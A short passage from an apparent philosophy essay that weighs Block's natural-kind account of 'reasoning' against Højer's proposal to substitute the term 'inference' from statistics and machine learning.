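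If "reasoning" names a natural kind, psychologists could discover which processes it covers. But Block also thinks that Martians whose minds worked quite differently could be intelligent, and he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. Until someone can say more about it, the appeal to natural kinds gives researchers nothing to test.

Højer would rather replace "reasoning" with "inference", which has an established meaning in statistics and machine learning. That might help researchers in those fields, but philosophers already disagree about what an inference requires, so they would probably have the same argument about the new word.
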